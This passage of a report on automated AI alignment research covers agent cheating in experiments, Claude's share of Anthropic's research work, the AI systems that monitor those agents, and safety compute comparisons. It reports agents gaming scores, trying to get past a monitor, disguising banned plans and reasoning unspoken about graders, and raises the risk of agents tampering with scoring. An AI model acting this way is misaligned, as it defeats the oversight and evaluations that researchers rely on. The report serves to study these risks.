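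That scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, or disguised a banned plan. One rerun reached the top three on a leaderboard by luck, but none of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating.

The 2.4% includes only cheating that another model could recognise from what the agents wrote and did. Researchers using natural language autoencoders had found unspoken reasoning about graders during the training of Opus 4.8, the model used as the researcher here. A similar check on the agents, even on a sample, would have been informative. It was less necessary here than for work without a score, because held-out tests catch many kinds of cheating whatever the agent was thinking. But Chen and colleagues warn that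 their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

The agents used white-box methods on the models they were training. In the April experiment, a method that scored 0.93 looked for a direction in the strong model's activations that separated true from false answers. In August, about a quarter of the proposed methods used activation steering. The winning method for reducing sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from flattery, then trained the model to imitate that copy.

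### How much of the research Claude leads

Leike had expected AI to take over research one kind of task at a time. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how far this had gone in the company's own AI research and development. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which the top level means AI works without people. One level down, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

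Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude also did most of the rating. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the 26% is too high. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. The figure covers AI development as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much alignment or interpretability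 research Claude leads.

People still have an advantage in deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test based on real research sessions. At 129 points where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, a Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

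Anthropic also relies heavily on AI to supervise these agents. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of those transcripts, IT之家 reports.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

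Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an automated researcher might speed up AI progress more than alignment. One reason to expect this, according to Chen and colleagues, is that capability research gets quick feedback, while the worst alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### Six per cent and twenty per cent

Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023 measures something different, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

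Anthropic's 6% is a share of the compute it used for research in one week. OpenAI pledged 20% of all the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, while 6% of Anthropic's research compute grows as the company does. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by 2023, and Anthropic now uses 1,000 units for research over a comparable period, the pledge would be 20 units and Anthropic's 6% would be 60. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's pledge could in fact be the larger amount.

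The categories also differ, since Anthropic counted safety work in general and OpenAI's pledge was for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% is a poor measure of its total safety effort. That is reasonable, but an automated alignment researcher is meant to turn compute into alignment progress. If such systems work as well as the two experiments suggest, labs should have more useful ways to use compute on safety, and a lack of them would be a weaker explanation for a low share.

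### OpenAI's new dates

In autumn 2025, after the Superalignment team had ended, OpenAI set itself a new target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has reached that goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

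OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it reports "strong progress" towards this. The target date is about 20 months after Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished. The aim has also broadened from solving alignment, as OpenAI planned in 2023, to advancing both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.
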